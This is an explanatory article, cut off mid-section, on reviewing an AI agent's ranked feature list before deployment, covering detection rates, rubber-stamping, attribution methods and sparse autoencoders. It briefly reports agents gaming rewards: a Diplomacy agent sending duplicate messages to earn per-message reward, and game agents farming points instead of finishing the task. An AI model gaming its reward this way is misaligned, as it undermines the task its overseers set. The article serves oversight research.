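# Checking an AI Agent's Most Important Features Before It Runs: Error Detection, Trust and Rubber-Stamping

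## What a feature check is and what it is meant to catch

In a feature check, a person reviews an AI agent before it starts work. The reviewer reads a short ranked list of the features that most influence the agent's behaviour and decides whether any of them makes no sense for the task. An agent here is a system that chooses its own actions step by step towards a goal, such as a robot that carries parcels or a program that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. Most current agents run on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples or trial and error. Because nobody writes down the rules these agents follow, the reviewer can't read them beforehand, and the list is an attempt at a readable substitute.

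Suppose an operator is about to send a delivery robot out on a new round. The screen lists five features in order of influence: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the movement of pedestrians ahead, the colour of the recipient's front door, the height of the kerb and the remaining battery charge. All are relevant to the job except door colour, which doesn't show whether an address is right. Perhaps most customers in the training runs had red doors, and the robot found the right house nearly every time when engineers tested it on the same streets. The operator can hold the robot back and ask why door colour is on the list.

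The robot is invented, but real systems can depend on equally odd features. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* describes a résumé-screening tool whose two best predictors of an employee's success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse.

A feature is anything an agent's behaviour can depend on. In simple systems it is an input variable, such as battery charge, or a part of an image. It can also be a concept people already have a name for. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that choose their moves from quantities such as the distance between a paddle and a ball, so that an expert can read those quantities and delete any that look wrong. The features of large networks are rarely this easy to read, because each number inside the network mixes traces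 of many quantities. Researchers separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal activity as a few active features. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this for robot arms and gave the resulting features names such as "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it also fitted recordings they had not used to choose it.

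An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to an action or output. It can be computed in several ways, and sorting features by attribution gives the ranked list. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no real connection to the task, like the door colour. A flawed agent scores well in tests but relies on the wrong features or ignores ones it needs. Ignored features are harder to spot because the only sign of them is their absence from the list.

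### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers usually test an agent on examples held out from training. A spurious correlation in the training examples will normally appear in the held-out examples too, so an agent that relies on it passes the test. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to drive by imitating a person. The camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The agent can match the recorded driver almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. When the agent drives on its own, no person is braking, so the light stays off and the agent has no cue to brake.

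The same paper reproduces results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a near-photorealistic driving game. One agent received the car's past positions and another did not. The agent with the past positions predicted held-out driving better (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989). But when it drove for itself, it went little more than half as far as the other agent and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision figures have wide margins of error, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but the agent with the past positions also needed more interventions. De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in the video game Pong when they printed the player's previous action on the screen.

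Delfosse and colleagues found that, even without such tampering, high-scoring Pong agents could be relying on the opponent's paddle, which the game moves to follow the ball, rather than on the ball itself. When the opponent was hidden, such an agent failed even to catch the ball. Yet its moves had looked sensible on importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that matter most to an action. A reviewer who saw only those maps would have had little reason to object.

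The problem persists in current robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), such models can succeed by going to the place where an object usually is, regardless of the instruction. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, describe a robot that may pick up a bowl when told to push it, because the word "bowl" appeared in training only with picking up. The verb would be missing from a list of that robot's main features.

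Their measurements also show that an operator who sees only success rates can miss large differences in how policies fail. Two versions of one robot policy, trained with different remedies, completed 52 and 56 per cent of 50 test cases, a difference well within chance. Liu and colleagues then ran 50 trials of each of two probes. With a distracting object near the wrist camera, the version trained on pictures with decoy objects failed 36 per cent of trials, while the version trained on extra recordings of random and failed movements failed 64 per cent. In the trials that tested whether the policy would lift a gripper that had closed on nothing, they failed 80 and 44 per cent respectively.

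### What a person can add

The best-known case of a reader catching such a flaw comes from medicine and involves a predictive model rather than an agent. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) recounts that in 1995 the computer scientist Rich Caruana was working with a team whose models were to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A rule-learning program trained on the same data as Caruana's model produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, and conversations with physicians suggested this was because doctors treated them more intensively. Caruana's model would have marked these patients as low-risk. A doctor reading the rule could spot the danger, but no accuracy figure could have exposed it, because the model predicted deaths accurately.

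*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that the researchers chose a more transparent logistic regression over a more accurate neural network because the network might have contained other patterns that would be harder to find.

There is some dispute about what had gone wrong. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the model was right about who dies under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen to a patient they sent home. On this account, later researchers who reset the asthma term by hand, along with others that seemed counterintuitive, did not fix the real mistake. That seems right, and it shows a limit of the check. The odd asthma term was a good reason to stop under either explanation, but it did not show what to repair. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022)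 edited a model of this kind so that asthmatic patients had average risk, but conceded that their true risk might well be higher.

Who reads the list also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained in how AI fails. It took physicians to catch the asthma rule, and someone who knew a great deal about neural networks but nothing about pneumonia might have let it through.

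### Neighbouring forms of review

Most of what people call human oversight of AI happens later than a feature check. A person may approve each action while the agent runs, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls by its usual name, a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Investigators may also look back at a failure and try to explain it. The method of Ahmed and colleagues serves both monitoring and diagnosis. It raises an alarm during a run when internal features depart from their pattern in successful runs, then identifies the features responsible. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the method can distinguish a decision to close too early from a misjudgement of where the bowl is. A check before operation would list the same sort of features, but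 this method identifies them only once the robot is already failing.

People who verify robots generally judge behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reviewers who compare two recorded runs, score a run moment by moment, take over from a running robot, or judge a computer-generated video of a robot. None of these tasks involves reading a list of features.

Much of the evidence on how well people check AI comes from such work, and it should be applied to feature checks with care. Someone who approves actions sees many cases, each with an answer that experimenters can score. Someone who investigates a failure already knows that one occurred. But someone who reviews a feature list has to judge a wide range of future behaviour from a few words, and may wait months to learn whether they were right.

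### Hits, misses and false alarms

All these reviews can be scored the same way, using signal detection theory, the statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to the detection of AI errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built it into a general framework for human oversight. In a feature check, the signal is a flaw in the agent, and there are four possible outcomes.

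| | Reviewer rejects the agent | Reviewer accepts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Agent is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of flawed agents that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound agents that the reviewer rejects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice.

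Neither rate means much alone. Take 20 agents, ten flawed and ten sound, and three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Flawed agents rejected | Sound agents rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | −1.69 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Reads the list | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

The reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is of no use, since no agent ever gets to work. The last two columns bring this out. Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells flawed agents from sound ones, and the criterion measures the reviewer's general leaning, with negative values for a readiness to reject. The formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them, are

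d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the figures in the table follow a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. By this measure the blanket refuser and the blanket approver are equally blind and differ only in their leaning. A test that counts hits alone "rewards suspicion", in the paper's phrase. (Half the agents in the example are flawed to keep the arithmetic easy; at work the share is likely to be far smaller.)

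The best criterion depends on the stakes. Holding back a sound delivery robot delays a morning's parcels, whereas releasing a flawed one may injure someone, so a fairly suspicious reviewer can be the right choice. But being more suspicious doesn't make a reviewer more sensitive to the difference between flawed and sound work, and a change to the check may affect suspicion or sensitivity without affecting the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as overseers, hypothesizes that longer accounts of how a system reached its answer make overseers reject more work, including correct work, without necessarily making them worse at telling flawed work from sound.

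Gaube and colleagues set out three conditions for successful monitoring that closely fit the feature check. The relevant cue has to be available, so the door colour must appear on the list. The reviewer has to notice it. The reviewer also has to interpret it correctly, as a fault in the robot rather than a clever strategy that a non-expert wouldn't understand. A miss can come from a failure of any of the three, and the remedies are very different. For example, better attribution methods don't help a reviewer who doesn't read the list.

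### Trust, reliance and the rubber stamp

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system. Reliance is whether the person accepts, overrides or ignores its output. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they have to observe reliance. *Beyond AI advice*, for instance, took cases in which a person's first decision disagreed with the AI's and measured how often the person switched to the AI's decision, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Trust and reliance don't always match, since an operator who has doubts about the robot may still start it when running late.

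Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Trusting too little is also a problem, because a person who trusts nothing ends up doing all the work by hand. In a feature check, the reviewer relies on both the agent and the feature list, and may accept a bad agent because the list looks thorough.

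Rubber-stamping is approving routinely, without an examination that could have led to refusal. It need not involve any trust. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, and warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, a standard that a signature alone does not meet. Careful and careless approvals of a sound agent leave the same record, so the difference may stay hidden until reviewers encounter a flawed agent.

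### The CREST guidance

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends something close to the feature check in a guide for system developers: where possible, they should provide a dashboard of the salient features an AI system uses. CREST favours showing a subset because, it says, working memory holds five to nine features, or four to six meaningful groups of them. It adds that features extracted to explain one output may not hold for the system as a whole, which is a serious reservation for a check meant to cover everything an agent will do. CREST reports no trial of such a dashboard.

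The guide also makes the most direct objection to the idea, which is that people are very good at justifying any combination of features after the fact, especially one that fits a story they already had in mind. They may therefore use the list to confirm what they already believed. A companion guide, CREST's *AI and Senior Managers*, makes a related point that when a system comes with no explanation, people supply one from their own beliefs and hunches. Its example is Pong, where it says the AI calculates where the ball will end up and ignores the path it takes. That explanation is itself a plausible story, but the agents that Delfosse and colleagues examined were following the opponent's paddle.

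An operator might rationalise the delivery robot's use of door colour by reasoning that older houses in the district tend to have dark doors, that older houses have steps, and that a robot on wheels needs to know about steps. CREST suggests letting people run "what-if" tests, in which they change a feature and see what happens to the output. For the delivery robot, they could repaint the door in a simulator and check whether the robot still stops at the right house.

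## How the ranked list is produced

Repainting the robot's door in a simulator is, on a small scale, how analysts produce many ranked lists. They change or hide one feature, run the agent again and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this for every feature in many situations gives a large table of scores, which still has to shrink to the five lines on the operator's screen. For the delivery robot the process might go like this:

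1. Choose situations: the analyst picks 1,000 moments from the robot's practice rounds.
2. Score the features: for each moment, a program computes an attribution for each of the robot's 40 features.
3. Combine: the program averages each feature's 1,000 scores.
4. Rank: it sorts the 40 averages.
5. Cut: it keeps the top five and drops the other 35.
6. Label: "input 17" becomes "colour of the front door".

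Door colour can drop off the list at almost any of these steps, including the first. For example, if every door in the 1,000 moments is red, a program that tests door colour by swapping in colours from other moments will only swap red for red. The swap changes nothing, so door colour scores zero.

A feature check needs an explanation of the agent's behaviour as a whole, which Saulières (2025) calls a global explanation in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Most attributions are local, meaning that each explains a single action, so the quality of the global explanation is limited by the sample of situations used to build it. Samples are often small, and one test for hidden behaviour in language models drew its features from 50 prompts. Instead of sampling at random, a method can pick out the stretches of behaviour that matter most, as one by Amir and Amir that Saulières describes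 does, but then someone has to define what matters before seeing the list.

### Scoring by blurring part of the picture

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a scoring method for agents that play old video games from the picture on the screen. To find out whether a spot on the screen matters, they blur it and compare the agent's output with and without the blur. This is perturbation saliency. The altered frame is

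Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

I is the original frame and A(I) is a blurred copy of it. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at the point (i, j) and fading with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Close to the chosen point, the new frame therefore takes more from the blurred copy, and far away it is the original. The score of that point at time t is

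S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

Here π is the set of raw numbers that the network computes for the possible actions before turning them into probabilities. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between each action's number before and after the blur. If the numbers for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0 before the blur and 1, 1 and 2 after it, the score is ½ × (1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5. Blurring a patch of empty background would leave the numbers almost unchanged, so the score would be close to zero.

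The blur changes only the latest frame, not what the agent has stored from earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring to the simpler method of covering the spot with a grey square, because a square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. Blurring a ball leaves it on the screen but makes its position less certain.

They tested the method on agents with a planted flaw. At the top of each frame they added "hint pixels" that encoded the move a strong player would make, and they trained agents to predict that player's moves. Control agents saw random values in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games and helped some of the surveyed students tell them apart. This was a favourable test because nothing in that strip of the screen should have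 influenced the agent. A bright patch on an object that belongs in the game is much harder to judge.

A saliency map scores places on a screen, so somebody also has to add up the scores over the ball, the paddles and so on to get a list of named items. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, considers this problem for analysts who check whether software has correctly identified aircraft in satellite images. It notes that common attribution methods rank pixels, while an operator who knows the subject but not AI prefers familiar concepts. People can choose the concepts by hand, but then the method finds only what somebody thought to look for. Programs can also discover concepts automatically, but the results may mean nothing to a person.

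### Scoring with Shapley values

Changing one feature at a time can miss important features when either of two is enough to determine the agent's action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a self-driving car at a junction with a road sign that gives a direction, "right", and a distance, "10 miles". One version of the car turns right if it sees either of these, and picks a side at random if it sees neither. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the car's turn, so both features would score zero, even though the car needs at least one of them to turn right reliably.

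The remedy is to test groups of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every group C of features that leaves out feature i. F is the set of all features, and |C| and |F| are the numbers of features in C and F. The function v(C) gives the agent's output when it knows only the features in C, so the second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins that group. The first bracket is a weight. If the features arrive one by one in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of C arrive before i. The Shapley value φᵢ is thus the average difference that a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders.

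At the junction, the output is the probability of turning right, which is 0.5 with no features and 1 with either or both. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each feature's score, its average contribution, is 0.25. A second version of the car uses only the direction, so the direction scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. The two cars behave identically when the whole sign is visible, so only the scores distinguish them.

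Beechey and colleagues prove that Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and with none. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and two features that always make the same difference get the same score. If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another the rest, its scores are the average of the two policies' scores, weighted by how often it follows each. Exact values take a lot of computing time because forty features form about a trillion groups, so analysts usually estimate the values from a random sample of feature orders.

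The proof doesn't define what it means for an agent not to know a feature. A trained network needs a value for every input, so an unknown feature can't simply be left out. Beechey and colleagues considered retraining the agent with fewer features, but that would produce a different agent. They also considered a special "unknown" value, but an agent that never saw this value in training can't be expected to interpret it correctly. The remaining option is to fill in plausible values for the unknown features and average the results. There are two ways to choose those values.

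### One Pong agent, two lists

Suppose a simplified Pong agent relies only on the enemy's paddle, which follows the ball exactly. At one moment, the ball and the enemy's paddle are both high on the screen, and the agent moves its own paddle 6 pixels above its average position. Let v be the paddle's height above that average, so v is 6 here and 0 when the agent has no information.

The first option is to vary the features independently. To hide the enemy's paddle, the analyst puts it at random heights and leaves the ball where it is. This agent never looks at the ball, so knowing only the ball's position gives v(ball) = 0. Knowing the enemy's paddle position gives v(enemy) = 6, and adding the ball's position doesn't change that, so v(both) = 6.

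The second option is to infer the hidden feature from the known one. In this game, the enemy's paddle is always high when the ball is high, so the analyst fills in a high position for the paddle. The agent reacts to that position, and v(ball) is 6.

| | Varied independently | One predicts the other |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| v(ball) | 0 | 6 |
| v(enemy) | 6 | 6 |
| v(both) | 6 | 6 |
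| **Score of the ball** | **0** | **3** |
| **Score of the enemy's paddle** | **6** | **3** |

Two features can arrive in only two orders. In the left-hand column, the ball adds 0 and the enemy's paddle adds 6 in either order. In the right-hand column, whichever feature arrives first adds 6 and the other adds 0, so each averages 3.

A reviewer who receives the first list has a good chance of noticing the problem, because the agent is supposed to hit a ball but gives it no weight. The second list gives the ball and the opponent equal weight, which is roughly how a person might describe playing table tennis. Both lists come from the same agent, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

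*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) defends independent variation for describing a particular model and prediction for describing the correlations in the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the predictive version misleading when features are highly correlated. Its example is a function that returns its first input. A second input that correlates with the first still receives credit, although the function never uses it.

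Independent variation has its own weakness, which is that it creates situations that can't occur. In the Pong example, it puts the ball at the top of the screen and the enemy at the bottom. The agent never saw this in training, so the network's response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the independent and predictive versions a "catch-22". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the predictive version can reveal hidden dependencies by spreading credit among correlated features. If door colour is correlated with the wealth of a street, for instance, the predictive version could give a score to wealth, which the robot never measures but may in effect be responding to.

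Independent variation seems the better default for a feature check. The reviewer wants to know what this agent depends on, and a spurious signal is by definition correlated with something legitimate, so the predictive version splits the credit between them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also recommends independent variation for finding faults in a model, and adds that it is much simpler to compute. But an analyst who uses the standard method for agents may get the predictive version. Beechey and colleagues mainly use prediction, filling in hidden features from the situations the agent meets in its normal operation, though their framework allows either version.

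Disagreement of this kind is common across attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two competent analysts using different methods could therefore give an operator noticeably different top-five lists for the same robot. Sarpong and Commey want every published ranking to state its assumptions, but an operator who gets a five-line list is unlikely to see them.

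### The real Pong agents

The example simplifies a case that Delfosse and colleagues discovered by accident. Their agents are concept bottleneck models, in which all information must pass through a layer of quantities that people have named before it can affect the output. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. The second uses human-written functions to compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. The third uses those relations to choose an action. The researchers first train this third stage as a small neural network, then convert it into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow.

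On Pong, the tree chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The agent still averaged 17.2 points, compared with a human reference score of 14.6. Delfosse and colleagues investigated this rule and found a 99.6 per cent correlation between the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle in 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been more reliable to follow.

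The researchers tested this interpretation with two altered versions of the game. In one, the enemy still plays but is invisible, and in the other, it stops moving once it has returned the ball. With the enemy invisible, both the concept agents and ordinary neural network agents that had learned from the raw picture dropped to the level of random play, so the flaw did not come from the bottleneck. To fix it, the researchers deleted the enemy from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible enemy.

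The ordinary agents' sensible-looking importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that such maps are accurate and detailed enough. But the maps may have been correct. An agent's output may respond to all three objects and still be useless without one of them, and a reviewer couldn't have detected that dependence from the map. Greydanus and colleagues found that their own Pong agent's map showed little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and concluded that the agent had memorised a winning routine against a predictable opponent. The two teams trained their agents with different methods, so the maps don't contradict each other, but they do show that little can be assumed about an agent from its score.

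The bottleneck's success may carry over only partly to a feature check. The people who spotted the odd rule had built the system, and they were reading a decision path for a particular moment, which gives more information than a ranked list. They also took object positions almost directly from the game's memory, which a delivery robot can't do, though adding artificial errors to those positions noticeably harmed learning in only one of the nine games. The researchers report that the agents performed about as well as ordinary networks on all nine. The harder limit is that somebody must name the concepts in advance. Delfosse and colleagues say that their set of concepts can't yet express a maze, which the game MsPacman requires.

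Another of the games, Kangaroo, shows a fault that a list of features is unlikely to reveal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents stay there. "Position of the nearest monkey" would look normal in a list for this game, because the fault is in how the agent uses that information.

### Finding features inside a network

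Most current agents have no bottleneck, and their features have to come out of the network after training. A layer of a network produces a long row of numbers at each step. To separate the quantities mixed together in that row, a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, one per feature, and rebuilds the row x from a few of them:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u is a direction, each α says how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training keeps two quantities small at once, the error in the rebuilt row and the total activity of the features:

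‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot arm that has six features and is reaching for a bowl. At one moment, the features' activities are 0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.5. The three active features mean "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". One of the inactive features is "gripper near the bowl". Together, these values indicate that the arm is about to close its gripper too early.

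To name a feature, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead chose a set of concepts beforehand and matched features to them by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active. A name has to reach a minimum on both. For names that describe a decision, they also forced the feature to a high value and watched how the robot arm moved. In the model OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most a quarter to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 movement concepts. A label supported by such a test deserves more confidence than one based only on similarities among examples.

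Labels from language models are much cheaper, and they may be the only way to label hundreds of thousands of features. But their scores can overstate their quality. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite findings that randomised baselines can earn similar automatic labelling scores to real features. Robot features are harder to label because a robot outputs movements, with no words to suggest a name. To get round this, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found the key moments in recordings of the arm's path, grouped similar ones, and used a model that reads images to write a short description of each group.

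The rebuilt activity is only an approximation, and it can leave out something the robot needs. Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's version while the robot worked. In OpenVLA the autoencoders reproduced at least 91 per cent of the variation in that activity, yet task success fell from 68 per cent to almost nothing at three of the four layers tested and to about 35 per cent at the fourth. A second robot model, π0.5, kept a success rate above 95 per cent throughout. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is fragile because it picks each movement from a fixed set of steps, so small errors make it pick the wrong step and then build up. With OpenVLA, a list drawn from the autoencoder's features would describe a network that mostly fails at its tasks.

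Researchers also disagree about whether features from robots carry over to new situations. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier team, Swann and colleagues, found at most one feature in ten to be general, while the rest were active only in a narrow set of recordings. For OpenVLA, the general share was below one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues blame the earlier method, which averaged all the activity for a camera frame before looking for features, and they found many general features by treating each part of the frame separately. This matters a great deal for a check before operation, because an operator can't learn anything about next week's round from a feature that only identifies one past recording.

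### Features from the agent's text

Yan and colleagues took features from a model other than the one their agent ran on. The agent ran on Qwen3 and learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. The researchers fed records of its games to another language model, Gemma 3, and collected the features that became active as Gemma processed the text.

This method needs only a transcript, which is convenient because many companies that deploy agents have no access to the agent's neural network. It can also reveal real faults. The agent earned a small reward for every message it sent, and the features showed it sending duplicates. They also showed duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward and so could not have been found from the reward figures.

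But features of this kind describe what the agent wrote. Suppose an agent that handles refunds is more generous to customers with certain surnames and never mentions it. Gemma's features might show that the emails contain surnames, but not that the surnames affected the refunds. With features from the agent's own network, an analyst could in principle test this by changing one of them and seeing whether the refund changes. A feature list should therefore state which network its features come from, because a label such as "customer's surname" can mean either that the topic came up or that the agent acted on it.

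### Ranking thousands of features

The autoencoder that Yan and colleagues used has about 262,000 features. For each token, a word or part of a word, they kept up to 100 of the most active features. They then reduced each feature to one number per game in four ways: whether it was active at all, its highest activity, its average and its sum. They used two kinds of correlation to compare each of these with the stage of training, which gave eight rankings. Different sorts of features came top in different rankings, so the researchers pooled all eight. A language model then rated each feature in the pool from 1 to 5 for how much it revealed about the agent's behaviour, and the researchers discarded those rated below 3.

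*AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviour in language models, filters more bluntly. It keeps the 50 most active features for each token, and a language model then removes those that concern grammar or other low-level features of the text. The model also removes tokens whose active features don't form a coherent group. Such filtering is hard to avoid, but it means the language model makes most of the selection before any reviewer sees an item. A spurious signal may well look like an incoherent or trivial feature, so a filter for coherence could remove it.

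Neither method ranks features by influence. A feature can be strongly active without affecting what the agent does, and a correlation with training or reward doesn't show that the feature caused anything. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for researchers who examine models that sort texts into categories. The tool's table adds a more practical measure, how often the model is wrong on texts that activate each feature. This should help with ordinary weaknesses, but it could mislead reviewers about a flawed agent that relies on a spurious signal such as door colour. The signal gives the right answer in testing, so door colour would appear with a low error rate.

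The best test of a ranking is to alter its top features and see whether behaviour changes. Jin and colleagues tested four rankings this way on robot arms. The first put features at the top if their activity jumped, dropped or spiked at key moments such as a grasp. The second ranked features by average activity around those moments, the third by average activity over the whole task, and the fourth at random. In OpenVLA, altering the features that changed at key moments affected the robot most. In π0.5, the results depended on the part of the network. The part that processes images and instructions hardly reacted to changes in single features, while the part that produces movements broke down when the top features from nearly any of the non-random rankings were altered. No ranking was best everywhere, but the OpenVLA result counts against the simplest way of combining scores, a plain average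 over everything the agent does.

### What a list of five leaves out

Ranking features by their average score puts those that rarely matter low on the list, even if they matter a great deal when they do. For example, the delivery robot might cross the road whenever it sees a green light, including the green sign of a chemist's shop. If the sign appears in one of the 1,000 moments and scores 50 there, its average is 0.05, so it ranks far below battery charge, which scores 0.2 in every moment. Ranking by the highest score instead would put the sign near the top, along with every feature that had a single unusually high score. Yan and colleagues say a major limitation of their method is that features are rarely active, and a short sample of text often contained no instance of the behaviour in question.

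Combinations suffer in a different way. The ball and the enemy's paddle scored 3 each when one predicted the other, but quite different agents can produce the same pair of scores:

| How the agent uses features A and B | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Each adds its own share | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Only the two together have an effect | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |

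Suppose A is darkness, B is wet ground and the output is how much the robot speeds up. In the last row, the robot speeds up only on dark, wet evenings, when it should slow down. The operator sees "light level" and "wet ground" on the list and has no reason to object, because a careful robot should take both into account. Yan and colleagues found that many features meant little on their own until a language model grouped them. For example, four features about empires and royal titles together showed that the agent had started playing Napoleon. But they grouped features with similar descriptions, so their method would not have grouped darkness with wet ground.

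A list of the most important features leaves out those the agent wrongly ignores, because they score zero or close to it and so rank last. Greydanus and colleagues found several such features when they examined agents that played badly. In MsPacman the agent did not track the ghosts it was supposed to avoid, and in the racing game Enduro it focused on distant mountains instead of the car ahead. They could see what was missing because they knew the games. Noticing that the agent did not track the ghosts led them to the cause, which was that it lost no points when a ghost caught it.

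An analyst can make such gaps visible by listing the features the job requires before looking at any scores, then printing those features' scores even when they are zero. The method of Ahmed and colleagues comes close to this. Because they chose their concepts in advance, they can report that "gripper near the bowl" stayed inactive when it should have been active. A list of the most active features would have left it out. For the delivery robot, an entry reading "pedestrians: 0" would be hard to overlook, but it would appear only if the analyst had varied the features independently. If pedestrians in the practice rounds usually walked near parked cars, and the robot was avoiding the cars, the predictive version would still give pedestrians a fairly high score.

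## Tests without people: does the list show the flaw at all?

If a robot ignores pedestrians but its list still gives them a fairly high score, the operator can't find the fault by reading more carefully. Researchers can test for this problem without recruiting readers by building a model or agent with a known flaw and comparing its explanation with that of a sound one. If the two look the same, a reviewer who has only the explanation can do no better than guess.

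This puts a ceiling on what a feature check can achieve. Let p be the share of flawed agents whose flaw shows in the list, and f the reviewer's false alarm rate. A perfect reader rejects every agent whose flaw shows. The other flawed agents have lists that look like those of sound agents, so the reader rejects them at the rate f. The highest possible detection rate is therefore

p + (1 − p) × f

If the list shows the flaw for 60 out of 100 flawed agents and the reviewer rejects one sound agent in ten, the reviewer can catch at most 64 per cent of flawed agents (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). A better list or other knowledge about the agent can raise that limit, but training the reviewer can't.

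### Planted flaws in image models

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in models that classify pictures. The models predicted a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified a dog's breed. The researchers added a signal to the training pictures of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. The other signals were vertical stripes and a blurred background, which is much harder to see.

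A model trained on such pictures may or may not come to depend on the signal, so the researchers measured its dependence with a spurious score:

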